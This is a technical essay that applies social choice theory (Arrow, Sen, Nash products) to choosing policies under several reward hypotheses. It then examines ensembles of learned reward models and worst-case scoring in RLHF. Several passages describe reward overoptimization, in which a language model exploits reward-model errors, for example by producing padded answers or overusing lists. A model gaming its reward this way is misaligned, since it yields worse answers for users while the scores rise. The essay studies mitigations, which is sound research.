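Each scaling method took its unit from something outside the hypotheses' preferences, such as the units of the features, the other available policies or a chosen reference. On one view, this was unavoidable because no formula can compute a common scale from the hypotheses alone, so either a person supplies one or the agent uses a rule that doesn't need one.

Economists reached a version of this view in social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. The agent's problem has the same form if we treat each reward hypothesis as a voter and each policy as an option. Like returns, the numbers that represent a person's welfare may have an arbitrary zero and unit, so economists asked which comparisons between people each decision rule requires.

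### What each rule has to compare

Sen's *On Weights and Measures* (1977) treats the conditions that theorists place on decision rules as limits on the information those rules can use. For example, if a ranking must stay the same whenever one voter's unit changes, it can't depend on facts about units. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes comparisons of levels, units and zeros. The three-policy example illustrates these comparisons. Safe, bold and wait return 6, 10 and 3 under hypothesis A, and 5, 1 and 6 under hypothesis B.

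"Safe returns more under A than under B" is a level comparison, and adding 10 to B's returns makes it false. "Switching from safe to bold gains as much under A as it loses under B" is a unit comparison. Offsets don't affect it, but doubling A's returns makes it false. A zero comparison concerns only whether a return is above or below zero. Subtracting 4 from A's returns moves wait below zero, but multiplying them by a positive number never changes their signs.

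| Rule | What it compares across hypotheses | Survives a separate offset for each? | Survives a separate scale for each? | Survives one offset and scale shared by all? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Levels | No | No | Yes |
| Expected value | Differences between policies | Yes | No | Yes |
| CVaR | Levels and differences | No | No | Yes |
| Minimax regret | Differences from each hypothesis's best return | Yes | No | Yes |

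Because maximin uses only levels, applying the same increasing function to every return also leaves its choice unchanged. Cubing every return in the example changes the lowest returns to 125 for safe, 1 for bold and 27 for wait, so maximin still picks safe. With credences of 0.4 in A and 0.6 in B, the expected values become 161 for safe, 401 for bold and 140 for wait, so an agent that maximizes expected value switches from safe to bold.

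In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being*, Blackorby and Bossert (2004) survey theorems about which rules are possible given the comparisons available. Suppose a rule treats all voters alike, prefers whatever every voter prefers, and is continuous, meaning that small changes in welfare don't cause large changes in the ranking. If only welfare levels can be compared across voters, the rule must rank options by the welfare at one fixed position, such as the lowest, the middle or the highest. Maximin uses the lowest.

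### Arrow's theorem with returns instead of rankings

In 1951, Kenneth Arrow published a proof that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options satisfies five plausible conditions. Rankings leave out how strongly people prefer one option to another. Sen (1999) recalls a theorem from his 1970 book showing that adding this information doesn't help if it can't be compared between people. The table restates the conditions for an agent with several reward hypotheses.

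| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule works for every possible set of returns |
| Ordering | The rule ranks all the policies, possibly with ties, and without cycles |
| Weak Pareto | A policy with a higher return under every hypothesis ranks higher |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The ranking of two policies depends only on the returns of those two |
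| Non-dictatorship | No single hypothesis determines the ranking whenever it strictly prefers one policy |

Sen's version also requires the ranking to stay the same when each hypothesis's returns are given their own offset and positive scale. With at least three policies, no rule satisfies all of these requirements.

When the zero and the unit are arbitrary, two returns carry no information beyond their order. Under A, safe returns 6 and bold returns 10. A suitable scale and offset can turn these into 0 and 1, or into 0 and 1,000, and can turn B's 5 and 1 into any other pair in the same order. Independence restricts the rule to these four numbers, so the rule can use only the fact that bold returns more under A and safe returns more under B. This is the main step in the argument, and Blackorby and Bossert prove it in general.

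With two hypotheses, the rest of the proof is short. Blackorby and Bossert also require policies with equal returns under every hypothesis to tie, which stops the rule from favoring a policy for its name. It then has to treat every disagreement between A and B in the same way, and it has only three options:

- It could call every disagreement a tie. Safe then ties with bold. A new policy worth (7, 5.5) also ties with bold, because A favors bold and B favors the new policy. The new policy must therefore tie with safe, although it is better than safe under both hypotheses, which violates weak Pareto.
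- It could always side with A, which makes A a dictator.
- It could always side with B, which makes B a dictator.

The theorem explains why the scaling rules reacted to policies that the agent would never choose. Consider an agent that divides each hypothesis's returns by their range and then averages them by credence. Shifting or rescaling each hypothesis separately does not affect its choices. It also satisfies weak Pareto and has no dictator, so it must violate independence, as it did when a disastrous policy made it switch from safe to bold.

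Sen responds by allowing comparisons between people, and he argues that rough ones are often enough. We can accept that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than the other Romans together lost, even if we can't put everyone's welfare on one exact scale. Sen calls this partial comparability. In the three-policy example, expected value and minimax regret both pick safe as long as the factor on A's returns is between 0.5 and 1.25. If Alice is confident that the right factor is between 0.6 and 1.2, she can choose safe under either rule without knowing the factor exactly.

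### How hypotheses differ from voters

Voters usually count equally, but an agent may have 99% credence in one hypothesis and 1% in another, so Szabo and colleagues weight each hypothesis's vote by its credence. The theorem still applies, because the argument above doesn't depend on the hypotheses counting equally. For any fixed credences, one hypothesis still dictates, and the credences can only affect which one. A rule that always follows the most probable hypothesis would satisfy every condition except non-dictatorship. This is less objectionable than letting one citizen decide every election, but a robot that is 90% confident that lava is harmless would ignore the 10% chance that it isn't.

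Fairness to the worst-off person is a common reason for using maximin in a society. It doesn't carry over to reward hypotheses, because only one of them is true, whereas all the voters in an election have to live with the result. If B is true, a low return under A doesn't harm Alice. An agent needs a different reason to use maximin, such as caution about its own ignorance.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) that people should treat uncertainty about values the same way as uncertainty about facts. In their example, Sophie is deciding whether to eat chicken. She is certain that she ought not to eat an animal that is a person, but she doesn't know whether chickens are persons, and she can't tell whether her doubt concerns what chickens experience or which experiences make something a person. It would be strange if her decision depended on which kind of doubt she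 had. Expected utility is the standard rule for uncertainty about facts, so they take expected value as the default for moral theories. This is a good argument against treating hypotheses as interest groups, but it applies only when the theories' values are already comparable.

Universal domain may also be too demanding for an agent, because reward hypotheses from the same evidence often have much in common. For example, the target has the same weight in both Lavaland hypotheses.

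### Voting with ranks or budgets

A rule can also avoid offsets and scales by using only each hypothesis's ranking of the policies. In a Borda count, a policy gets one point for each policy ranked below it. When the points are weighted by credence, safe scores 1.0, bold 0.8 and wait 1.2, so the agent picks wait. Suppose the agent can also carry out bold in two slightly worse ways, with returns of (9.9, 0.9) and (9.8, 0.8). The scores become 2.2 for safe, 2.8 for bold and 2.4 for wait, so the agent switches to bold.

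Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, objects to the Borda count because it depends on how one divides the options. MacAskill had proposed a measure over the options to prevent this, but Tarsney doubts that a natural one exists. He prefers a method based on pairwise contests between options. But with only two hypotheses, a credence-weighted majority in each contest follows the more probable hypothesis, which is B in the example.

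Ecoffet and Lehman test Nash voting, which gives each theory a fixed budget of votes for an episode. At each step, the theories vote for or against the available actions, and the agent takes the action with the highest credence-weighted total. A learning algorithm trains each theory's voting strategy to raise that theory's own return, so the scale of the returns gives no theory extra influence.

The scheme has two weaknesses. A theory gains nothing by saving votes in an episode where little is at stake for it, so raising the stakes for another theory doesn't increase that theory's influence. All of a theory's votes may also go to an action it ranks only slightly above the others, which can prevent a compromise that is acceptable under every theory. Ecoffet and Lehman also found it hard to reach stable voting strategies in training.

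### Accepting only changes that no hypothesis counts as a loss

The remaining rules use a reference policy, such as standing still, to give every hypothesis a zero point. A unanimity rule accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as the reference under every hypothesis:

$$J_i(\pi) - J_i(\pi_{\text{ref}}) \ge 0 \quad\text{for every } i.$$

As with any comparison to a reference, offsets and scales don't affect whether a policy passes. If the reference returns 2 under A and 0 under B, the gains are (4, 5) for safe, (8, 1) for bold and (1, 6) for wait, so the rule accepts all three policies but gives no way to choose among them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the rule that ranks one option above another only when everyone prefers it has the same limitation, because it often leaves options unranked.

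If the reference is undominated, as safe is, the rule may permit no other policy. A different policy can pass only if it matches the reference under at least one hypothesis and does at least as well under the rest. A designer who already has a good policy may find this acceptable, but the agent can't trade a small loss under one hypothesis for a large gain under another.

The rule also gives a veto to hypotheses with very little credence. Suppose a policy beats the reference under 99.9% of the posterior. If the agent represents the posterior by 1,000 independent samples, the chance that at least one of them vetoes the policy is about 63%. With 10,000 samples, a veto is almost certain. An agent that draws more samples to represent the same beliefs more accurately will therefore accept fewer policies. One fix is to accept a policy if the credence in the vetoing hypotheses is below a limit,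 which requires the agent to measure how likely the policy is to fall short of the reference.

### Minimizing the probability of falling short

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, study a policy that an optimizer trains on a noisy estimate of the reward. They define the risk of the update as the probability that the new policy's true return is no higher than that of the reference policy it started from:

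$$\mathrm{Risk} = \mathbb{P}\big[\pi(R)^\top r^* \le \pi_0^\top r^*\big].$$

Here $R$ is the noisy estimate, $r^*$ the true reward, $\pi_0$ the reference policy and $\pi(R)$ the policy trained on $R$. The products are expected rewards. The true reward is fixed, and the probability is over the noise in the estimate.

An agent with several reward hypotheses has the opposite problem. It knows which policy it is considering but not which reward is true. We can adapt the definition by adding up the credences of the hypotheses under which the policy falls below the reference:

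$$\mathrm{Shortfall}(\pi) = \sum_i p_i\,\mathbf{1}\big[J_i(\pi) < J_i(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big].$$

The bracket equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Multiplying hypothesis $i$ by $a_i > 0$ and adding $b_i$ changes the gap between the two returns to $a_i\big(J_i(\pi)-J_i(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big)$. The sign of the gap stays the same, so the shortfall probability does not change.

The two probabilities lead to the same change of policy in one special case. Banerjee and colleagues assume Gaussian noise with covariance matrix $\Sigma$. They prove that, for sufficiently small updates, the risk is lowest when the optimizer uses $\Sigma$ to measure distance from the reference, so that moving toward answers with uncertain rewards is penalized more. In their illustration with three options, an optimizer that ignored the noise had a 39% chance of doing worse than choosing uniformly at random.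 Taking the noise into account reduced this to 0.15%.

Now suppose that the agent had no prior opinion about the rewards. After seeing $R$, its credences are Gaussian, centered on $R$, with covariance $\Sigma$. If $d$ is the change in the policy's probabilities, the chance of falling short is

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{R^\top d}{\sqrt{d^\top\Sigma d}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The fraction is the expected gain divided by its standard deviation, and the direction that maximizes it is the one in Banerjee and colleagues' theorem. Doubling $d$ doubles both parts of the fraction, so a tiny change and a large one in the same direction have the same chance of falling short, although the large one can lose far more.

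The rule's main drawback is that it ignores how far a policy falls short of its reference. Suppose the Lavaland robot has 90% credence that lava is harmless and 10% that it is ruinous, and its reference is standing still, which returns 1 under both hypotheses. The straight route has a 10% chance of returning less than standing still, whether ruinous lava has weight −10 or −5,000. Even at −5,000, the rule would prefer this route to one with an 11% chance of returning 0.01 less than standing still.

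Even the treatment of ties can determine the choice. If the map has no detour, the robot must either drive through the lava or stay where it is. The shortfall formula uses a strict inequality, so standing still has a shortfall probability of 0 and the robot stays. If equal returns count as failures, as in Banerjee and colleagues' definition, standing still fails with certainty and the straight route fails with probability 10%, so the robot drives through the lava no matter how harmful that is. Their definition suits their purpose of judging whether training achieved any improvement, but it is a poor rule for an agent that is allowed to do nothing.

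The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar method from poverty measurement, the head-count rule, which ranks options by how many people fall below zero. It requires knowing only whether each person is above or below zero. Because many options have the same count, the encyclopedia's version breaks ties by choosing the option that is better for one person picked in advance. The shortfall rule also needs a tie-breaker. With the reference worth (2, 0), safe ties with a policy worth (5, 4) because neither falls short of the reference, even though safe is better under both hypotheses.

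### Multiplying the gains

The Nash product takes more account of the size of gains. It comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining and differs from Nash voting. The agent computes each policy's gain over the reference under every hypothesis, multiplies the gains, and picks the policy with the largest product. With the reference worth (2, 0), the products are $4 \times 5 = 20$ for safe, $8 \times 1 = 8$ for bold and $1 \times 6 = 6$ for wait. Doubling every return under A, including the reference's, doubles all three products, so the agent still picks safe. Maximin over the same gains switches from safe to bold when B's returns are multiplied by 10.

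To include credences, the agent can raise each gain to the power of its credence. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted average, so the agent maximizes

$$\sum_i p_i \log\big(J_i(\pi) - J_i(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big).$$

Rescaling hypothesis $i$ by $a_i$ adds $p_i\log a_i$ to every policy's score, so the ranking of policies stays the same. With credences of 0.4 and 0.6, the weighted products are 4.6 for safe, 2.3 for bold and 2.9 for wait.

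All the gains must be positive. Otherwise a policy worth (0, −3) would have gains of −2 and −3, whose product is 6, the same as wait's. The agent must therefore discard every policy that falls below the reference under any hypothesis, which gives each hypothesis the same veto it has under unanimity. The table compares the three rules for several references, using unweighted products.

| Reference's returns | Policies that pass unanimity | Shortfall probability of safe, bold, wait | Nash product of safe, bold, wait |
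|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | all three | 0, 0, 0 | 20, 8, 6 |
| (5.5, 0) | safe, bold | 0, 0, 0.4 | 2.5, 4.5, – |
| (1, 4.5) | safe, wait | 0, 0.6, 0 | 2.5, –, 3 |
| (6, 5), the same as safe | safe | 0, 0.6, 0.4 | 0, –, – |

The Nash product picks safe, bold or wait depending on the reference, even in the first three rows, where the reference is worse than safe under both hypotheses. When safe is the reference, no policy has a positive product. Once the reference is fixed, however, adding policies doesn't change how the rule ranks the existing ones. Minimax regret, by contrast, switched from safe to bold when rash, worth (13, 0), became available. With the reference worth (2, 0), rash has a Nash product of 0, and safe still has the highest product.

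In Lavaland, with standing still as the reference, the straight route gains 5.3 if lava is harmless and 0.3 if it is ruinous with weight −5, while the detour gains 3.6 either way. The weighted product favors the detour once the credence in ruinous lava exceeds about 13%, compared with 34% for expected value. If the weight is −5.29, the straight route gains only 0.01 under ruinous lava, and the threshold for the weighted product falls to about 6%. At −5.3 the gain is zero, so any positive credence in ruinous lava favors the detour. Making lava even worse has no effect, because the straight route is already excluded.

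The rules also differ in how hard they are to compute. In a small, known environment, unanimity adds one linear constraint per hypothesis to Brown and colleagues' linear program. The sum of logarithms is concave in the program's variables, so standard convex optimization can maximize it. Minimizing the shortfall probability is harder because the agent must decide which hypotheses to let the policy fail under, and the number of combinations doubles with each added hypothesis.

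## Worst-case scoring with ensembles of learned reward models

Because developers of language models rarely have a handwritten reward function for good answers, they collect human comparisons between answers, fit a neural network called a reward model to those comparisons, and train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Every reward model has errors, and long training tends to exploit them, so the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. Researchers call this overoptimization. One precaution is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and give each answer the lowest score that any of them assigns. This rule applies maximin to one answer at a time, with each reward model serving as a reward hypothesis.

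### A free constant for every prompt

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, which dates from 1952. It is the earlier model of noisy comparisons with $\beta$ set to 1 and with $r(x,y)$, the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, in place of a trajectory's return:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

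Training adjusts the network to maximize the average of $\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$, where $y^+$ is the answer the person preferred and $y^-$ the one they rejected.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that only score differences matter, so a constant added to both scores cancels. Because both scores in each term belong to the same prompt, the constant $C(x)$ can differ between prompts, such as 3 for one and −40 for another. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that with enough comparisons the estimated reward converges to the true reward up to an additive constant.

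The constants start to matter when a rule combines the scores of several models.

Suppose annotators compared a brief answer and a full answer to the same prompt. Two reward models both learned to score the full answer 1 point higher, which corresponds to a predicted 73% chance that a person prefers it. During training, the language model starts to produce a padded answer of a kind the annotators never saw. Model 1 scores the padded answer above the full one, and model 2 scores it below the brief one. The table gives the original scores, and then the scores with 4 added to all of model 2's.

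| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Lowest | Model 2 plus 4 | Lowest after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| brief | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| full | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| padded | 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3.5 |

Before the change, the minimum selects the full answer. Afterward it selects the padded one, because model 2's score is never the lowest and so has no effect. Both models still fit the annotators' comparisons as well as before. Subtracting 4 from model 2's scores would instead make model 1 irrelevant. Since the constants can differ from prompt to prompt, the minimum may come from model 1 on one question and model 2 on the next for reasons unrelated to the answers.

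As with safe, bold and wait, the offset does not change which answer has the highest average, but it can change which answer ranks first under a rule that subtracts a penalty for disagreement. When the score is the average minus half the variance between the models, the full answer scores higher before the offset (2, against 0.2 for the padded one) and the padded answer scores higher after it (3.7 against 2).

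### The minimum of raw scores

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of ensembles as a way to reduce overoptimization in language models. It compared three ways of combining scores: the mean, the minimum (which it calls worst-case optimization) and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judgement, both to label the training comparisons and to grade the results. The ensembled reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, and each ensemble contained five, trained on identical data with different random seeds. In some runs, the experimenters flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators.

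In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model generates $n$ answers (up to 12,500), and the one with the highest combined ensemble score is kept. In reinforcement learning, the combined score is the reward. In best-of-$n$ sampling with 44-million-parameter reward models, all three ensemble rules beat the average single model, by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, selecting by the mean led to overoptimization, but selecting by the minimum or with the variance penalty did not. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization, but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the initial language model.

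Choosing answers by the ensemble's minimum reward often gives results close to choosing by the mean. With noisy labels and best-of-$n$, answers chosen by the minimum beat those chosen by single reward models 58.3% of the time, compared with 57.8% for the mean. The gap was wider in reinforcement learning with the smallest reward models (57.9% compared with 50.8%), though the standard deviations were more than 3 points.

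The paper's method and training details include no step that normalizes the scores, and the formula takes the minimum of the models' raw outputs. Coste and colleagues argue that the minimum prevents overoptimization as long as at least one model does not overestimate the true reward. That argument assumes that every model's scores have the same zero point as the true reward. In the example, model 2 ranks the padded answer last with or without the extra 4, but taking the minimum fails to rule that answer out once the 4 is added.

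The good results suggest that the constants were not far apart in these ensembles. This is plausible because the members started from the same pretrained network and were trained on the same data, differing only in the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the data. In an ensemble of models from different sources, the constants could be further apart.

### A penalty that fixes the constant

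Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding*, stated the problem directly. If models choose different values for $C(x)$, they write, "order statistics like median and minimum are meaningless". They add a term to the training objective that pulls the sum of each pair's scores toward zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)\big] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\big(r(x,y^+)+r(x,y^-)\big)^2\big],$$

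where $\eta$ is a small positive number. (The paper prints a plus sign before the penalty, which would reward large sums, since training maximizes this objective.)

When a prompt has one pair, the penalty is zero if the two scores are equal and opposite. The gap between them can take any value, so the penalty does not weaken the learned preference. In the example, both models would score the brief answer −0.5 and the full one 0.5. The padded answer then gets 2 from model 1 and −1.5 from model 2, so the full answer has the highest minimum score. Every model's zero is now the midpoint between the scores of the answers that people compared. For prompts outside the training data, the zero depends on how each network generalizes.

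To see how much reward models differ, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each one five times per task, for 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, holding helpful dialogue, and writing summaries faithful to their source. The reward models for the last task learned from labels on individual examples instead of pairs, so their scores had no free additive constant and needed no penalty to fix one.

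Each ensemble had five members, which either came from different pretraining runs or shared one. A much larger reward model graded the results. Best-of-$n$ summaries from the 3-billion-parameter models beat the starting model's summaries 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with the mean of an ensemble that shared pretraining, and 90% with the mean of an ensemble that did not.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that the minimum performed worse overall than the mean, the median and the mean minus the standard deviation, although the differences between rules were generally small. On the Reddit summaries, the minimum did slightly better than the mean for the smaller reward models, and they suggest that high variance may matter more for these models. The same explanation would fit the results of Coste and colleagues, who used even smaller reward models and noisy labels. A cautious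 rule can help when models make large errors that differ from one another, but as the models get more accurate, the minimum loses more than it gains.

All ensemble members share some errors, and no way of combining their scores removes these. In the dialogue task, about 8% of the answers in the human data were formatted as lists. After training, the proportion rose to roughly 50% with the ensemble and with three of the five reward models used alone. If every model overrates lists relative to other answers, their minimum does too, even if their zero points are perfectly aligned.

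Both studies used models that are now outdated, and they left open how much of an ensemble's disagreement comes only from constant offsets between the reward models and what to do when the models also differ in scale. Later work on language models has turned to these two questions.

### How much disagreement is only an offset

Banerjee and colleagues, in a paper first posted in November 2024 and revised in October 2026, report measurements that bear on the first question. The paper describes ten independently trained reward models. According to an appendix, they share one frozen network, Gemma-2B, and each has its own final layer, called a head. All ten heads learned from the same comparisons. The researchers measured how much the heads varied in their scores for an accepted answer and in the difference between their scores for the accepted and rejected answers. They used four datasets from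 RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models that covers chat, safety and reasoning.

If a head's errors on two answers were independent, the variance of the difference would be the sum of the two variances. In general,

$$\mathrm{Var}(r_1 - r_2) = \mathrm{Var}(r_1) + \mathrm{Var}(r_2) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_1, r_2).$$

Each row of the table is one dataset. The second and fourth columns are based on the assumption that scores for rejected answers vary as much as those for accepted ones.

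| Mean variance of one score | Variance of the difference if errors were independent | Measured variance of the difference | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.22 | 8.44 | 2.37 | 0.72 |
| 4.95 | 9.90 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 5.56 | 11.12 | 1.56 | 0.86 |
| 4.71 | 9.42 | 0.09 | 0.99 |

If the heads' errors were independent, the score differences would have twice the variance of single scores. Their variance is instead much smaller than that of single scores, by a factor of about 50 in the last row. A head that scores one answer high therefore tends to score the other high by nearly the same amount. On these figures, between 72% and 99% of the apparent disagreement about an answer is a shift shared by both answers to the prompt, which does not affect the Bradley–Terry fit.

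A likely reason is the design of the heads. Each head computes a weighted sum of the same 2,048 activations, using its own weights. Any part of the activations that is common to both answers adds equally to both scores, so it cancels when training compares them. The head's weights on that part therefore stay close to their random starting values.

In the last row, the part of a head's score that both answers share has a standard deviation of about 2.2 across heads, compared with about 0.2 for the part specific to one answer. A minimum over the raw scores would therefore pick the head with the lowest constant on almost every prompt, and the other nine heads would contribute almost nothing.

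Banerjee and colleagues emphasize the variance that remains in the reward differences. If the heads differed only by constants, the differences would not vary across heads, so the remaining variance is real disagreement about preferences. This disagreement is considerable in the first row, where a variance of 2.37 gives a standard deviation of 1.5, enough to move a 50% preference to 82%. Heads on one frozen network also share most of their errors, as the T5 experiments would predict, so real disagreement could account for a larger share of the variance among separately trained models.

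The constants also affect methods that use the variance itself. The training method in the same paper, RAPO, aims to reduce the probability of falling short of a reference policy. It divides each reward by its estimated variance across heads:

$$S(x,y) = \frac{R(x,y) - c_x}{\sigma^2(x,y)},$$

where $c_x$ is a variance-weighted average of the rewards for prompt $x$. Subtracting $c_x$ removes the constant from $R$, but the estimate of $\sigma^2$ comes from the heads' raw scores and still contains their constants. Suppose the heads' real disagreement has variance 0.1 for one answer and 1 for another, and their constants add 4 to both. The variances become 4.1 and 5, and a tenfold difference in reliability shrinks to a factor of 1.2. The paper reports that the variances differ little between real candidate answers, and the constants may be part of the reason.

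In the fine-tuning runs, $c$ is averaged over a batch of prompts instead of one prompt, so each prompt's constant also stays in the numerator. If two answers to a prompt both score 2 below the batch average, dividing by variances of 1 and 4 gives them −2 and −0.5, so the less certain answer scores higher. RAPO with a 7-billion-parameter policy nevertheless did worse than the reference on only 5% to 7% of reward draws, compared with 28% to 64% for training on the plain reward and 27% to 62% for the variance penalty of Coste and colleagues.

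### Normalizing before the minimum

Many developers now train with GRPO, a method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and standardizes their rewards. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) writes the standardized reward of answer $k$ as

$$A^{(k)} = \frac{\hat r^{(k)} - \bar r}{s_r + \varepsilon},$$

where $\bar r$ and $s_r$ are the group's mean and standard deviation and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant. With one reward model, this removes the prompt's constant and its scale. With several, it matters when the standardization happens. In the example with 4 added, the lowest scores are 1, 2 and 3.5. Standardizing them leaves the padded answer on top, because the minimum has already discarded model 2.

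*DARC* (2026), a method for choosing among candidate answers, standardizes each reward model's scores separately for each prompt before combining them, because the models' scores may differ in both scale and offset. On the three example answers, model 1's standardized scores are −1.14, −0.16 and 1.30, and model 2's are 0, 1.22 and −1.22. The lowest scores for each answer are −1.14, −0.16 and −1.22, so worst-case scoring picks the full answer, which has the highest minimum, whatever scale and offset each model started with.

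*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) removes the constant offset from rewards but does not normalize their scale. Direct preference optimization trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, but the trained model still implies a reward, $\beta\log\big(\tilde\pi(a|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|x)\big)$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the initial model. The paper trains an ensemble, corrects each member's implied reward by a constant for each prompt, and then takes the minimum across members. Each constant is calculated from answers outside that member's share of the data. By convention, answers in the data have an average reward of zero for every prompt, so the data is again the reference point.

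The choice between these two corrections depends on whether the models already share a unit. Suppose a third model is almost indifferent and scores the brief, full and padded answers 2.00, 2.01 and 1.99. Standardizing turns these into 0, 1.22 and −1.22, the same scores as model 2, which has a strong preference. A gap of 0.01 can then be enough to rule out an answer. Models that learned from the same comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model already have roughly the same unit, because in each of them a gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the higher-scoring answer is preferred. For such an ensemble, subtracting a constant solves the main problem and preserves how strongly each model prefers an answer.

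Rewards of different kinds have no such common unit. *Two is better than one* (2026) trains language models with two signals that need no human labels. One is a vote among clusters of answers, which lies between 0 and 1. The other is the model's certainty about its own output, whose size depends on the vocabulary. When the researchers added the two signals and standardized the sum, the certainty signal dominated the gradient by roughly an order of magnitude, and accuracy fell. They instead standardized each signal within each prompt's group of responses before adding them, following the GDPO method.

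*Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) applies the same scheme to an image-generation model, combining a Bradley–Terry preference score with a 0-or-1 checklist for faithfulness to the prompt. Training on the preference score alone lowered faithfulness by 1.1%, and training on the checklist alone lowered the preference score by 2.5%. Training on the combination improved both, and it raised faithfulness by more than the 6.8% gained from the checklist alone. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) standardizes each reward over the whole training batch. This gives the rewards similar ranges but keeps differences between prompts, so it would not be enough for a minimum over Bradley–Terry scores.

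These experiments add the rewards instead of taking a minimum, so they show that scale matters but not how a worst-case rule performs after the correction. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), which trains agents to plan tasks on mobile phones, argues against standardizing each reward separately, because dividing a reward by its own spread changes its effective weight and can change which attempt ranks higher. It keeps the combined reward and divides by the group's standard deviation or a fixed floor, whichever is larger. The floor is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for a chosen high success rate $p$, which gives 0.3 when $p$ is 90%. A similar floor applied to each model in an ensemble would keep the indifferent model's small gaps small, since a gap of 0.01 divided by 0.3 is about 0.03.

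Standardizing within a prompt can also give extra weight to very easy or very hard prompts, because their rewards vary little. *Magistral* (2025) therefore standardizes over small batches of mixed prompts, although its tests found no significant difference between standardizing within a prompt, across a batch, or not at all. Those tests used one combined reward, where a poorly chosen scale affects the size of the training steps more than their direction.

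### When the constant means something

Subtracting each prompt's average score discards any information in the scores about the prompt as a whole. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured how much this loss hurts the selection of training data with a reward model. They took 378 prompts with four answers each, rated by people for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and kept the 30% of answers with the highest scores. Random selection would give an average rating of 2.83, and selection by the raw scores of six open reward models gave 3.20 to 3.33.

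They then had two small language models write twelve reference answers to each prompt, and subtracted the references' average score from every candidate's score. Each reward model still ranked the answers to any one prompt in the same order, but the subtraction replaced between 23% and 50% of the selected answers, and the average rating of the selected answers fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

Three of the six models had learned only from pairwise preferences, and they lost between 0.15 and 0.33. The Bradley–Terry objective does not determine their per-prompt constants, but the learned constants still indicated which prompts had good answers. The raw minimum is therefore less arbitrary than the algebra alone suggests, though training does not guarantee this.

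The experiment also supports collecting data that determines the constant. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained matched reward models with and without each prompt's average human rating as a target. For models of 1.7 billion parameters, adding the target raised the average rating of the selected answers by 0.118 points, but accuracy within prompts fell from 76.1% to 75.3%. An ensemble trained this way would share a zero point set by human ratings instead of by the average of whichever answers were available.

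*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes a bias that standardizing scores within a prompt does not correct. The Skywork reward model gave the same response a higher score under the white and male versions of a prompt. GRPO standardizes scores separately for each version, so it never compares scores across versions. The paper also warns that scores under different prompts may not share a scale.

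### The worst-off group of users

Sometimes each reward hypothesis represents the preferences of an actual group of people. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) builds on MaxMin-RLHF, which fits one reward model to each group's comparisons and trains the language model to maximize the lowest of the groups' rewards. Unlike with other reward hypotheses, fairness is a good reason to use maximin here, but the rule still compares reward levels across groups.

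Averaging over prompts reduces a group's constants to a single offset, $\mathbb{E}_x[C_g(x)]$. If this offset is 5 lower for group B's reward model than for group A's, training may treat B as the worst-off group however well the answers serve it, and improve only B's reward. Measuring each group's gain over the initial language model's answers would remove the offset.

A difference in scale would remain, and it can come from label quality. Suppose two groups care equally about a certain improvement, and members of both would choose the better answer 95% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fits a reward gap of 2.94 for group A. If a quarter of group B's labels are flipped at random, the better answer wins 72.5% of its comparisons, and the fitted gap is 0.97. The same improvement then adds about three times as much to A's reward as to B's. Because its labels are noisier, B stays the worst-off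 group for longer, and more of the language model's training goes toward raising B's reward.

SharedRep-RLHF addresses a related problem, which is that a small minority supplies too few comparisons to train an accurate reward model of its own. It learns features that the groups share, which should make the estimates more accurate but does not determine the constants, because comparisons within a group contain no information about how its satisfaction compares with another group's.

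*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) uses developers' judgments to supply part of the missing comparison. Adding up several rewards can hide a very low one, such as a poor score for political bias in an answer about an election. To address this, the paper sets a threshold for each reward at the lowest level developers find acceptable and gives less weight to gains above it. Such thresholds would give all groups or objectives a comparable zero point, as long as whoever sets them applies the same standard of "acceptable" to each.
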